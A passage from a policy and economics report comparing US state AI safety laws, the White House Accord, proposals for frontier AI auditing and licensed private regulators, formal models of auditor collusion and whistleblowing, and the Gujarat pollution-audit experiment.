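Congress could still displace all three laws, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had, and New York was going ahead with registration. SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it and to any federal contract whose terms strictly conflict with it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, which is the usual argument for a single federal rule. Davis Wright Tremaine instead sees a common model. Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share definitions but differ on deadlines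 and audits.

The states have already partly answered the complaint. California may designate a federal standard for incident reports that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then choose to follow that standard instead. A developer that makes this choice violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal standard. The standard may be only guidance, so California could end up enforcing a federal recommendation. Illinois has a similar procedure but will accept a federal regime only if it includes independent audits.

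Despite their gaps, these laws are the only one of the four designs compared here that an outside body can enforce today. States passed them without waiting for agreement on how to measure safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The Accord calls for four layers of control:

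1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

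The Accord is better than the state laws on follow-up, because it assigns two separate groups to make sure that repairs happen. But the company employs the internal team and hires the auditor, and no public authority has to receive the auditor's report. The last forum in the chain, in Bovens's terms, is the board committee, which, however independent of management, is still part of the organisation that should be giving the account.

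The Accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has examined a model.

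A company that misses a date faces no penalty. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. The task force has used firmer language, telling the companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That warning may worry a company that sells to the federal government, but it states no consequence.

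The main argument for the Accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois, which passed its law in July 2026, will not have its first audits until 2028. Rivals also face the same dates, so none is disadvantaged by going first. The dates are public, so journalists and investors can see who has missed one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the text leaves room for later laws or regulations. The signatories and their host seem to read the Accord differently from each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

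The Accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller, who covered the announcement, noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, but it still does not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

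### Anthropic's change of policy

A company can easily release itself from its own promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards that the most dangerous models would require, and that governments had been slow to act.

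The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little about a risk that several create. Yet competition was already evident in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to reconsider. Critics have held the change against Anthropic. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public statement in November cited the change.

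SB 53 would have made little difference. A large developer can materially change the framework it has published under that law without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can enforce a company's framework while it is in effect, but cannot stop the company from deleting a promise to pause. Anthropic's reasoning is a good argument for binding rules, because a duty to pause that applied to every developer would not let the least careful one set the pace.

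### A profession of AI auditors

The Accord and the Illinois law both require audits, but neither settles how deep they must go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. According to the paper, developers now usually grant such access through one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

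The paper centers on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an audit can be trusted. At AAL-1, the best that current practice offers, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The level matters because a company can truthfully advertise an independent audit after an AAL-1 review, even though the auditor could not have detected a well-prepared lie.

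Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise what the auditors may not see directly, though somebody would then have to check that system too. The audit would also cover models the company uses only internally.

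An annual report is a poor fit for a product that changes every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it rests on and to lapse when they no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would run between reviews. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, a developer could release several models between audits.

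To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

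This design provides strong review but weaker means of acting on the findings. The new body would discipline auditors, not developers. Pressure on a developer with a bad audit would come from its board, insurers and government departments that made audits a condition of purchase. A regulator would sometimes receive the full report too, but it would need powers from another law to act on it.

### Licensed private regulators

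In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a larger role for private firms, an idea they first set out in 2019. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones and so hand the job to standards bodies that industry dominates. Private actors then decide questions of value that belong to elected officials, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. The AI Act's reliance on CEN and CENELEC is open to the same criticism.

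Their remedy separates the goal from the method:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a ban on hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group without justification.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
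4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. The government audits the regulator against the outcome.

For the supermarket's hiring tool, a government would set the difference between groups it will tolerate, and rival firms would compete to find the cheapest reliable way of keeping employers within that limit. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce regulatory technology that the public sector is unlikely to build, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also be licensed in several countries, which would ease the patchwork problem without a treaty.

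All of this depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. It can judge a regulator of hiring tools by comparing how the regulator's clients treat similar applicants. Counting catastrophes would not work for regulators of frontier models, because strict and lax ones alike will have a count of zero until the first disaster. For rare and extreme risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise it wanted them to supply. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that the model will not work in all circumstances.

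Some state bills have taken up parts of the idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The New York bill on third-party verifiers is more modest. It adds an outside check but leaves regulation with the state.

| Design | Who reports | Who reviews | Who follows up | Sanction |
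|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Developer, to a state agency | The agency; in Illinois also an auditor whom the developer hires | Attorney general, who may sue | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois |
| White House Accord | Safety teams and auditors, to a board committee | Internal team and outside auditor | Internal team and board committee | None from outside the company, apart from bad publicity |
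| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, to an accredited auditor | The auditor, whom an "auditor of auditors" oversees | Board, buyers, insurers, sometimes a regulator | Auditor can lose accreditation; developer can lose contracts or insurance |
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, to a licensed private regulator | The private regulator, which the government audits | The private regulator | Penalties for the developer; loss of licence for the regulator |

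### Objections to private reviewers

The Illinois law gives some grounds for the old worry about regulatory capture. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028, although the Act takes effect in 2027. So a company helped shape the rules for its own future auditors. But the same amendments responded to Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state agency that will receive the reports, and a developer knows better than a legislator which secrets an audit could leak. The final House vote, 110 to 0 according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, is consistent with either a sensible compromise or a bill that no longer threatened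 anyone.

Some of the people behind these proposals also work for organisations with a stake in AI oversight. Clark works at Anthropic, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems. These ties are no reason to dismiss the arguments, and the industry is divided on regulation. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents.

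Auditor shopping is harder to prevent. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still pays the auditor and can pick a different one every year. Brundage and colleagues hope that standard terms will prevent shopping, and want other ways of paying auditors explored urgently. Regulatory markets let developers choose their regulator by design. Hadfield and Clark reply that the private regulators will compete on price and method while the government fixes the required outcome, which is convincing where the outcome can be measured. A simpler remedy is to let a public body pick the reviewer, as the EU now does for some of the systems that the AI Office supervises, but none of the American designs does this.

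There are also too few people who can do the work. Under the December dates, six of the largest AI developers have four weeks to hire auditors from the same small field, and any evaluator that accepts may already have done paid work for one of them. These constraints make the Illinois delay to 2028 look more reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with specialist endorsements, and consortia in which one firm supplies the security experts and another the model evaluators. They list expanding auditing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent unsolved problems.

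Cost is the weakest of the usual objections to auditing frontier developers. Audits would be a heavy burden for a start-up, but the Illinois audit rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Having to hold back a model until the auditor had finished might hurt a large developer, but the Illinois law avoids this delay by requiring an audit once a year rather than before each release. This gives up the chance to catch a fault before the public uses the model.

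Adding reviewers can also lead each one to do less. An internal team may relax because an auditor is coming, while the auditor relies on the internal team's tests and the board relies on both. After a disaster, the company can point to a clean audit report. The state laws partly guard against this by keeping the legal duties on the developer, whatever the auditor found, and Illinois requires a named lead auditor to sign. The Accord assigns repairs to both the internal team and the board committee but does not specify who is accountable if neither acts.

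### Government inspectors and courts

A government could examine the models itself instead of relying on intermediaries. Its inspectors would not depend on developers for business, could use classified information about threats, and could work for a body with the power to stop a release. The United States has taken a few steps toward this. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. A presidential order in June offered developers a way to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

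Supporters of private auditing doubt that any government can hire enough experts or move fast enough, and the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit suggests the doubt is reasonable. Government inspectors also answer to politicians, who may want a model released for economic or military reasons. But the shortage of experts affects private auditors too, and a government that cannot evaluate models will struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one, so some public testing capacity seems necessary under any of these designs.

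Courts provide another check, because a victim can sue without a regulator's permission. Damages can match the harm instead of stopping at $1 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer reason to take precautions that no statute lists. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies intact. The Illinois law creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the law itself. But courts act after the harm, a victim may be unable to prove which company's model caused it, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth. Insurance might help cover such a loss, and it could help more if insurers refused to cover a developer without a serious audit.

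Lawmakers can also offer developers protection from liability in exchange for meeting safety conditions. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it publishes a safety and security protocol and meets other conditions. SB 813 offered similar protection for certified models. Such protection can persuade companies to accept oversight they would otherwise resist, but it makes a careless review more harmful, because the victims of a fault that the reviewer missed may have nobody to sue.

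## What formal models predict when overseers need overseeing

Manheim and Homewood's measure multiplies the rates at which a single scheme covers, detects and repairs faults. A chain of several actors has more places to fail. Suppose a company breaks a rule, and somebody detects the violation with probability 0.8, reports it with probability 0.7, reviews the report properly with probability 0.6 and follows up with probability 0.5. The chain then corrects 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 16.8% of violations, although no link fails more than half the time.

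If a company gains €10 million from a violation and keeps it even when fined, a fine deters the violation only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least €10 million. With about a 17% chance of paying, the fine must be about €60 million. The AI Act's limit of 3% of turnover allows a fine that large only for companies with a turnover of at least €2 billion. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million deters a single violation only if the gain is $168,000 or less.

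| Change to the chain | Violations corrected | Fine that deters a €10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | €59.5 million |
| Extra approval step that works 90% of the time | 15.1% | €66.1 million |
| Follow-up improves from 0.5 to 0.9 | 30.2% | €33.1 million |
| Separate channel that works 30% of the time | 41.8% | €23.9 million |
| Better follow-up and the separate channel | 51.2% | €19.5 million |

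The separate channel might be a victim who sues, or an employee who goes straight to the regulator. A violation now escapes only if both routes fail, which happens 0.832 × 0.7 = 58.2% of the time. An extra approval step lets more violations escape, because it is one more step that has to work. Within the chain, improving the weakest link helps most. Ten more percentage points on detection raise the chain's overall success rate to 18.9%, while ten more on follow-up raise it to 20.2%.

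Multiplying the rates is exact if each one describes only the cases that reached that link. If the rates were measured separately, multiplying them assumes that the links fail independently, which may not be true, because some violations are easy to spot, describe and prove. If all four links succeed on the same cases, the chain corrects up to 50%, the rate of its weakest link. If each link tends to fail where the others succeed, the chain may correct none. Overlap between the separate channel and the chain lowers the total. The total is 30% if the channel catches everything the chain catches plus a little more, and 46.8% if it catches entirely different cases.

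An average correction rate can also mislead about deterrence. If the chain corrects a third of crude violations but none of the well-hidden ones, no fine, however large, would deter a company that plans a well-hidden violation.

### When honesty pays for the auditor

The 0.6 for review represents a reviewer who tries to find the fault and sometimes fails, but a reviewer may also find it and keep quiet. Let B be what an auditor gains from an undeserved favourable report, such as next year's contract. Let q be the probability that a back-check exposes the report, and L what the auditor then loses. The auditor gains B − qL on average by lying and nothing extra by being honest, so the auditor does at least as well by being honest if qL ≥ B.

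A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, used a back-check rate of 20%. At that rate, an auditor's loss if caught (L) has to be at least five times the gain from a false report (B). An auditor who would earn €1 million from keeping a client must therefore stand to lose at least €5 million. If the back-check misses half of the false reports it examines, the minimum loss doubles to €10 million.

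Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, reach the same condition for an inspector who has only the job to lose. An inspector who earns a wage of w and is caught with probability q accepts any bribe larger than qw. With a salary of €100,000 and a 20% chance of being caught, the inspector accepts anything above €20,000. The paper suggests varying inspectors' pay at random and keeping each amount secret, so that a company doesn't know how much to offer. In the simplest version of the model, this more than halves the cost of preventing violations under plausible assumptions. But the advantage can disappear if inspectors already differ in how reluctant they are to take a bribe and the company doesn't know how reluctant each one is.

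*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, final version 1986) began the modern theory of such bargains. In its example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment, a flat wage for the engineer is enough, because the engineer gains nothing by lying and the owner can base the worker's pay on the report. This arrangement fails when the worker can do the engineer hidden favours. Each reported fault lowers the worker's pay, so the two can understate the faults and share the extra pay. In the extreme case, where the owner never learns the true quality, the engineer is useless and the owner would do better not to hire one.

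The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later observes some result that depends on quality and ties the engineer's pay to it. An authority could similarly judge AI auditors by the later incident records of the systems they passed, though this would not help with disasters too rare to leave a record. Tirole expects most hidden favours to be something other than money, and expects long relationships to make them easier to enforce. This is a reason to rotate auditors even where nobody suspects a bribe.

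A supervisor can also accept a favour in return for not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this agreement, made before the supervisor investigates, from a later agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. An agreement not to look is harder to prove afterwards because there is no suppressed finding on file.

The bribe B is not fixed either, because the company decides how much to offer and will offer more if it has more to lose. This is the main lesson of *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), which models shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer. Maximum deterrence is therefore undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit and audits cost nothing.

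In the chain above, once a violation has reached the reviewer, an adverse finding leads to the €60 million fine half of the time, so a clean report is worth about €30 million to the company. With back-checks at 20%, the auditor would have to stand to lose €150 million, more than many audit firms could pay. If follow-up rises to 0.9, a fine of €33 million is enough to deter the violation, but the company is more likely to pay it, so a clean report is still worth €30 million. Raising both detection and reporting to 0.9 reduces the value of a clean report to about €21 million, because a smaller fine then deters the violation.

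### Who checks the checker

Kofman and Lawarrée also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but by assumption never collude. Such an external auditor can keep the internal one honest. Under the White House Accord the company hires both, so the model's most important assumption, that external auditors never collude, is also the least likely to hold.

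Three years later the same two economists dropped it in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), where a company can bribe either of two supervisors. If the regulator sends both at once, penalises the one whose report turns out to be false and rewards the other, the company has to divide its gain between two bribes. Both supervisors then report truthfully as long as the penalty and the reward each exceed half the company's gain.

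Auditing everything twice is expensive, so the paper next considers a second supervisor who appears only some of the time. The condition qL ≥ B applies again, but it now guarantees only that honesty is one possible outcome. If each supervisor expects the other to take the bribe, neither exposes the other. Neither then expects to pay the penalty, so it doesn't deter them, however large it is. The company and both supervisors prefer this outcome to the honest one.

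In Kofman and Lawarrée's solution, the regulator sometimes tells the second supervisor that somebody has already audited the company, and the company never learns whether the supervisor was told. A supervisor who was told also knows that the first one lied, and can collect a reward for proving it. To bribe that supervisor, the company would have to pay at least as much as the reward, which it cannot profitably do without knowing whether the supervisor was told.

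The scheme requires large rewards and penalties. With a gain of €10 million, a back-check rate of 20% and a regulator that informs half of the back-checkers, the paper's formula implies that a reward of €9.5 million works only with a penalty above €80.5 million. If the back-checker were incorruptible, a penalty of €50 million would be enough, with no reward. The scheme also requires that supervisors cannot talk to each other and seldom meet in the same roles again. That is plausible for a tax authority with thousands of inspectors, but much less so for the handful of organisations that can evaluate a frontier model.

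An auditor may be dishonest, but may also not bother to look. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version published 2012) begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check every night that the till matches the bills. A bonus for finding a mismatch tempts Bob to invent one, and a flat wage lets him skip the work. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which answer earns his wage without counting the money.

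The reward for finding a planted fault has to be much larger than the reward for correctly reporting no fault. Otherwise, a monitor could do well enough by always answering "no fault". If one case in 20 contains a planted fault and careful checking takes one unit of effort, the formula gives a reward of 20 units for finding a planted fault and about 1.05 for correctly reporting none. The US Transportation Security Administration applies the same idea when it superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors.

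Rahman also has an answer to the regress that Abbott and colleagues concede has no natural end. If a monitor takes a shortcut that has no observable effect, nobody needs to deter it, because the monitor still catches the same misconduct. Planted faults can reveal the shortcuts that do have an effect. The proof requires that payments can be as large as necessary, and the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor which faults are planted.

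That last weakness matters for AI. The airport authority controls the inspector's screen, but the developer controls the model that the auditor examines, so a regulator could hardly plant a flaw in it without the developer's help. As part of accreditation, the regulator could instead give auditors a separate model with flaws that only the regulator knows about. This would test whether auditors can find such flaws, but auditors who know they are being tested will work harder than they might for a paying client.

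Monitors' skills can also decay, as *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) shows in a model where monitors must keep investing to stay up to date and neither the monitor nor the company knows how good the monitor is. A monitor with an excellent reputation deters all cheating, so there is nothing to find and the investment seems pointless. As the monitor's skills fade, the company starts to cheat, partly to test how much the monitor can still detect. Each time the company gets away with it, the monitor becomes more discouraged, and monitors who have served for a long time without detecting anything begin to accept bribes. A term limit helps because the company gains less from learning about a monitor who will soon leave. AI evaluation methods go out of date quickly, so this mechanism probably matters more in AI oversight than in financial audit. However, rotation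 also discards what an auditor has learned about a complicated system.

### Reports that expose the person who made them

A whistleblower can bypass the auditor, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that a regulator can discourage whistleblowing by being too responsive. Suppose it investigates every company that an employee accuses and no others. An investigation then proves that somebody talked. The company can therefore keep employees silent by threatening to retaliate after any investigation, and as long as they stay silent, it never has to carry out the threat.

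The remedy is to investigate some companies that nobody has accused. A company that has frightened its staff into silence will then still be investigated occasionally. When that happens, it must either punish people who kept quiet, which also hurts the company, or show that its threat was empty. It can also be right to ignore some accusations, because responding to fewer of them makes it possible to investigate fewer companies that nobody has accused. With the payoffs in the paper's worked example, the best policy is to act on 50% of accusations and investigate about 5% of the cases without one. The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but the general result is that neither rate should be 0% or 100%.

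A regulator therefore cannot infer the amount of misconduct from the number of complaints under a single policy. An absence of complaints could mean that everybody behaves or that everybody is afraid to complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, in their general model, any level of complaints is compatible with any level of corruption. They advise a regulator to first provide enough cover for people to complain, then increase both rates of investigation in the same proportion and see whether complaints fall.

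Random investigations burden honest companies, and greater cover can encourage employees with grudges to make false accusations. A regulator may also struggle to explain why it ignored a credible warning about a dangerous model. For frontier developers, it would be safer to follow up every serious accusation and create the cover by other means. The annual audits in Illinois could provide that cover, because an auditor who asks about a disabled safeguard might have found the problem during routine work. California has no routine audit, and a developer's safety team may be so small that an inquiry from the attorney general would narrow the suspects to two or three people. SB 53 protects them by increasing the company's risk from retaliating, which the formal model treats as fixed.

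### How large a penalty can be

Most of these remedies require L to be large. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) examines how large L can get when the duty is human oversight of AI. The AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, but a client who buys an AI-assisted service can't tell from the output whether anyone has kept that ability. The seller can make its claim of oversight credible by promising to pay if the work fails.

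Let v be the value of the contract and θ the probability that the client can prove a failure. The pledge L must be at least v/θ to make up for failures that nobody proves. This is the honesty condition again, with θ as q and v as B. But L cannot exceed what the seller can pay or what a court will enforce. If clients can prove 85% of failures, the pledge must be at least 1.18v. If the system that produces the work and the system that checks it share an underlying model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and fewer failures will be found. If this halves the chance of proof, the pledge must be at least 2.35v.

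A court that enforces only compensation for the actual loss limits a pledge to 1 times that loss, which is too small unless proof is certain. Bauer places the United States and Austria in this category. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have allowed more, provided that the sum is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In the model, courts see an interest in preserving human oversight only if pledges succeed in preserving it, which they do only if courts enforce more than compensation. With Bauer's figures for England, this circularity gives two stable limits, 1 and 4 times the loss, with a tipping point at 1.77. If insurers withdrew for long enough, and sellers could not pay 1.77 times the value of a contract without them, the limit could fall to 1 and stay there after the insurers returned.

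The first part of this argument is simple and convincing, but the second is much more speculative. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and chose the numbers to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data. A proof checker has confirmed the core of the mathematics, but not the assumptions about courts. Bauer also declares a competing interest as the founder of a compliance firm. The limit applies only to penalties in contracts, and a legislature can set a fine at any multiple it likes, so the model is best read as a reason not to leave human oversight to contracts alone.

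### Whether a second reviewer helps

If one reviewer finds 60% of faults, and a second, equally good and working independently, finds 60% of the rest, together they find 84%. In the original chain, this would raise the share of violations that get corrected from 16.8% to 23.5%. The gain depends on how many of the faults missed by the first reviewer the second one finds. If the second finds only a quarter of them, perhaps because both use the same tests, the pair finds 70%. If the second finds none of them, the total stays at 60%, and the company has paid for a 2nd review that added nothing.

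That calculation assumes that both reviewers try as hard as one would alone. Rahman describes a general problem with shared work: each person bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only part of the benefit. For example, suppose every system has a fault. A careful review takes 40 units of effort and finds the fault 60% of the time, while a careless one takes no effort and finds nothing. If the fault gets through, each reviewer loses the equivalent of 100 units.

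A reviewer working alone is careful, because care costs 40 and avoids an average loss of 60. With a careful colleague, the first reviewer's care makes a difference only in the 40% of cases that the colleague misses, so it avoids an average loss of 24 and is no longer worth 40. One possible result is that one reviewer does all the work, and the pair finds 60% of faults, as before. The other is that each is careful in five cases out of nine, the rate at which the average loss avoided by care equals its cost. Together they then find 55.6% of faults, so adding the second reviewer makes the system slightly less safe.

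One fix is to make each reviewer lose 100 for every fault they personally miss, whatever the other finds. Both are then careful, and together they find 84% of faults. This requires a record of who examined what and someone to compare the two sets of findings. The other fix is to raise the shared loss to at least 167, which makes care worthwhile even for a reviewer with a careful colleague. The named lead auditor in Illinois is a step toward the first fix, while the Accord's shared duty to see to repairs is closer to the example that goes wrong.

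A back-check is a different kind of layer that suffers less from this problem. Its purpose is to make the first reviewer careful, so it can be worth having even if it never finds a fault. It must be unpredictable and examine the same system, and the person who does it must gain from a disagreement.

### Where the assumptions fit AI poorly

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model of two supervisors, each learns the truth without error and obtains proof of it, so when their reports differ, one of them has lied. Two honest auditors of an AI system can disagree about whether it is robust enough, because there is often no agreed threshold, as Buscemi and colleagues found. A back-check will therefore sometimes penalise an honest auditor. If back-checks contradict 70% of false reports but also 20% of true ones, a back-checked auditor who lied is only 50 percentage points more likely to be contradicted than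 one who was honest. If 20% of reports are back-checked, the penalty must then be ten times the gain from lying to deter it. Auditors might also hedge every conclusion to avoid the penalty. The models are therefore better suited to questions with clear answers, such as whether a developer ran a promised test, than to broad judgements of safety.

Back-checks also only work if the audited item stays the same between audits. A food inspector can seal a sample, but a developer may have updated its model several times before the second auditor arrives, and any difference between the two reports could come from the updates. A regulator using back-checks would have to make developers preserve the exact version the first auditor saw, along with the surrounding software.

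Most of these models also assume deliberate misconduct by people who weigh gains against penalties. That assumption works reasonably well for a company that hides a bad test result, but not for a fault that nobody at the company knows about. A fine can't directly deter such a fault, though it may persuade the company to look harder for it. The assumption also doesn't fit an AI system that acts as a reviewer. The system has no fee, licence or savings to lose, so the honesty condition can apply only to the people who chose it and answer for its mistakes.

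## Experiments on auditors, inspectors and human reviewers

In the formal models, auditors report honestly once they expect to lose more by lying than they gain. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat under incentives of that kind and traced the effect through to the factories' pollution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

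### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly private audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The High Court created the scheme with some safeguards. No audit firm may serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams must renew their certification every two years, and the regulator can strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. So Gujarat already had compulsory rotation and a form of accreditation, two of the remedies for capture that Abbott and colleagues list.

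These safeguards didn't produce honest audits. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and some reports reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. Measuring pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them. Plants still had to file reports or risk closure, but the duties to review the reports and follow up on them had largely lapsed.

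The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 plants that the audit rule covered in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
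- Engineering colleges that never audit plants of this class made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

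Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions at the plants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
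| Readings falsely reported as within the standard | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checkers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the standard in the final survey | 57% | 60% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. Most of those readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. The back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit, but they also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor bribed to hide pollution has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring.

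Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Better auditors do not explain the change, because the same audit firms reported differently under the two systems. Firms that worked under both at once (15 in the second year) reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired them directly.

About six months after the last audit visit, factories under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the improvement was in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had reason to think these readings were genuine, because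 the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal standard barely changed, because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution while the rest mostly carried on as before. This happened because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, and honest reporting changed behaviour only where follow-up was likely.

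The new system also did nothing about missing reports. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit. The researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

### Which part of the package mattered

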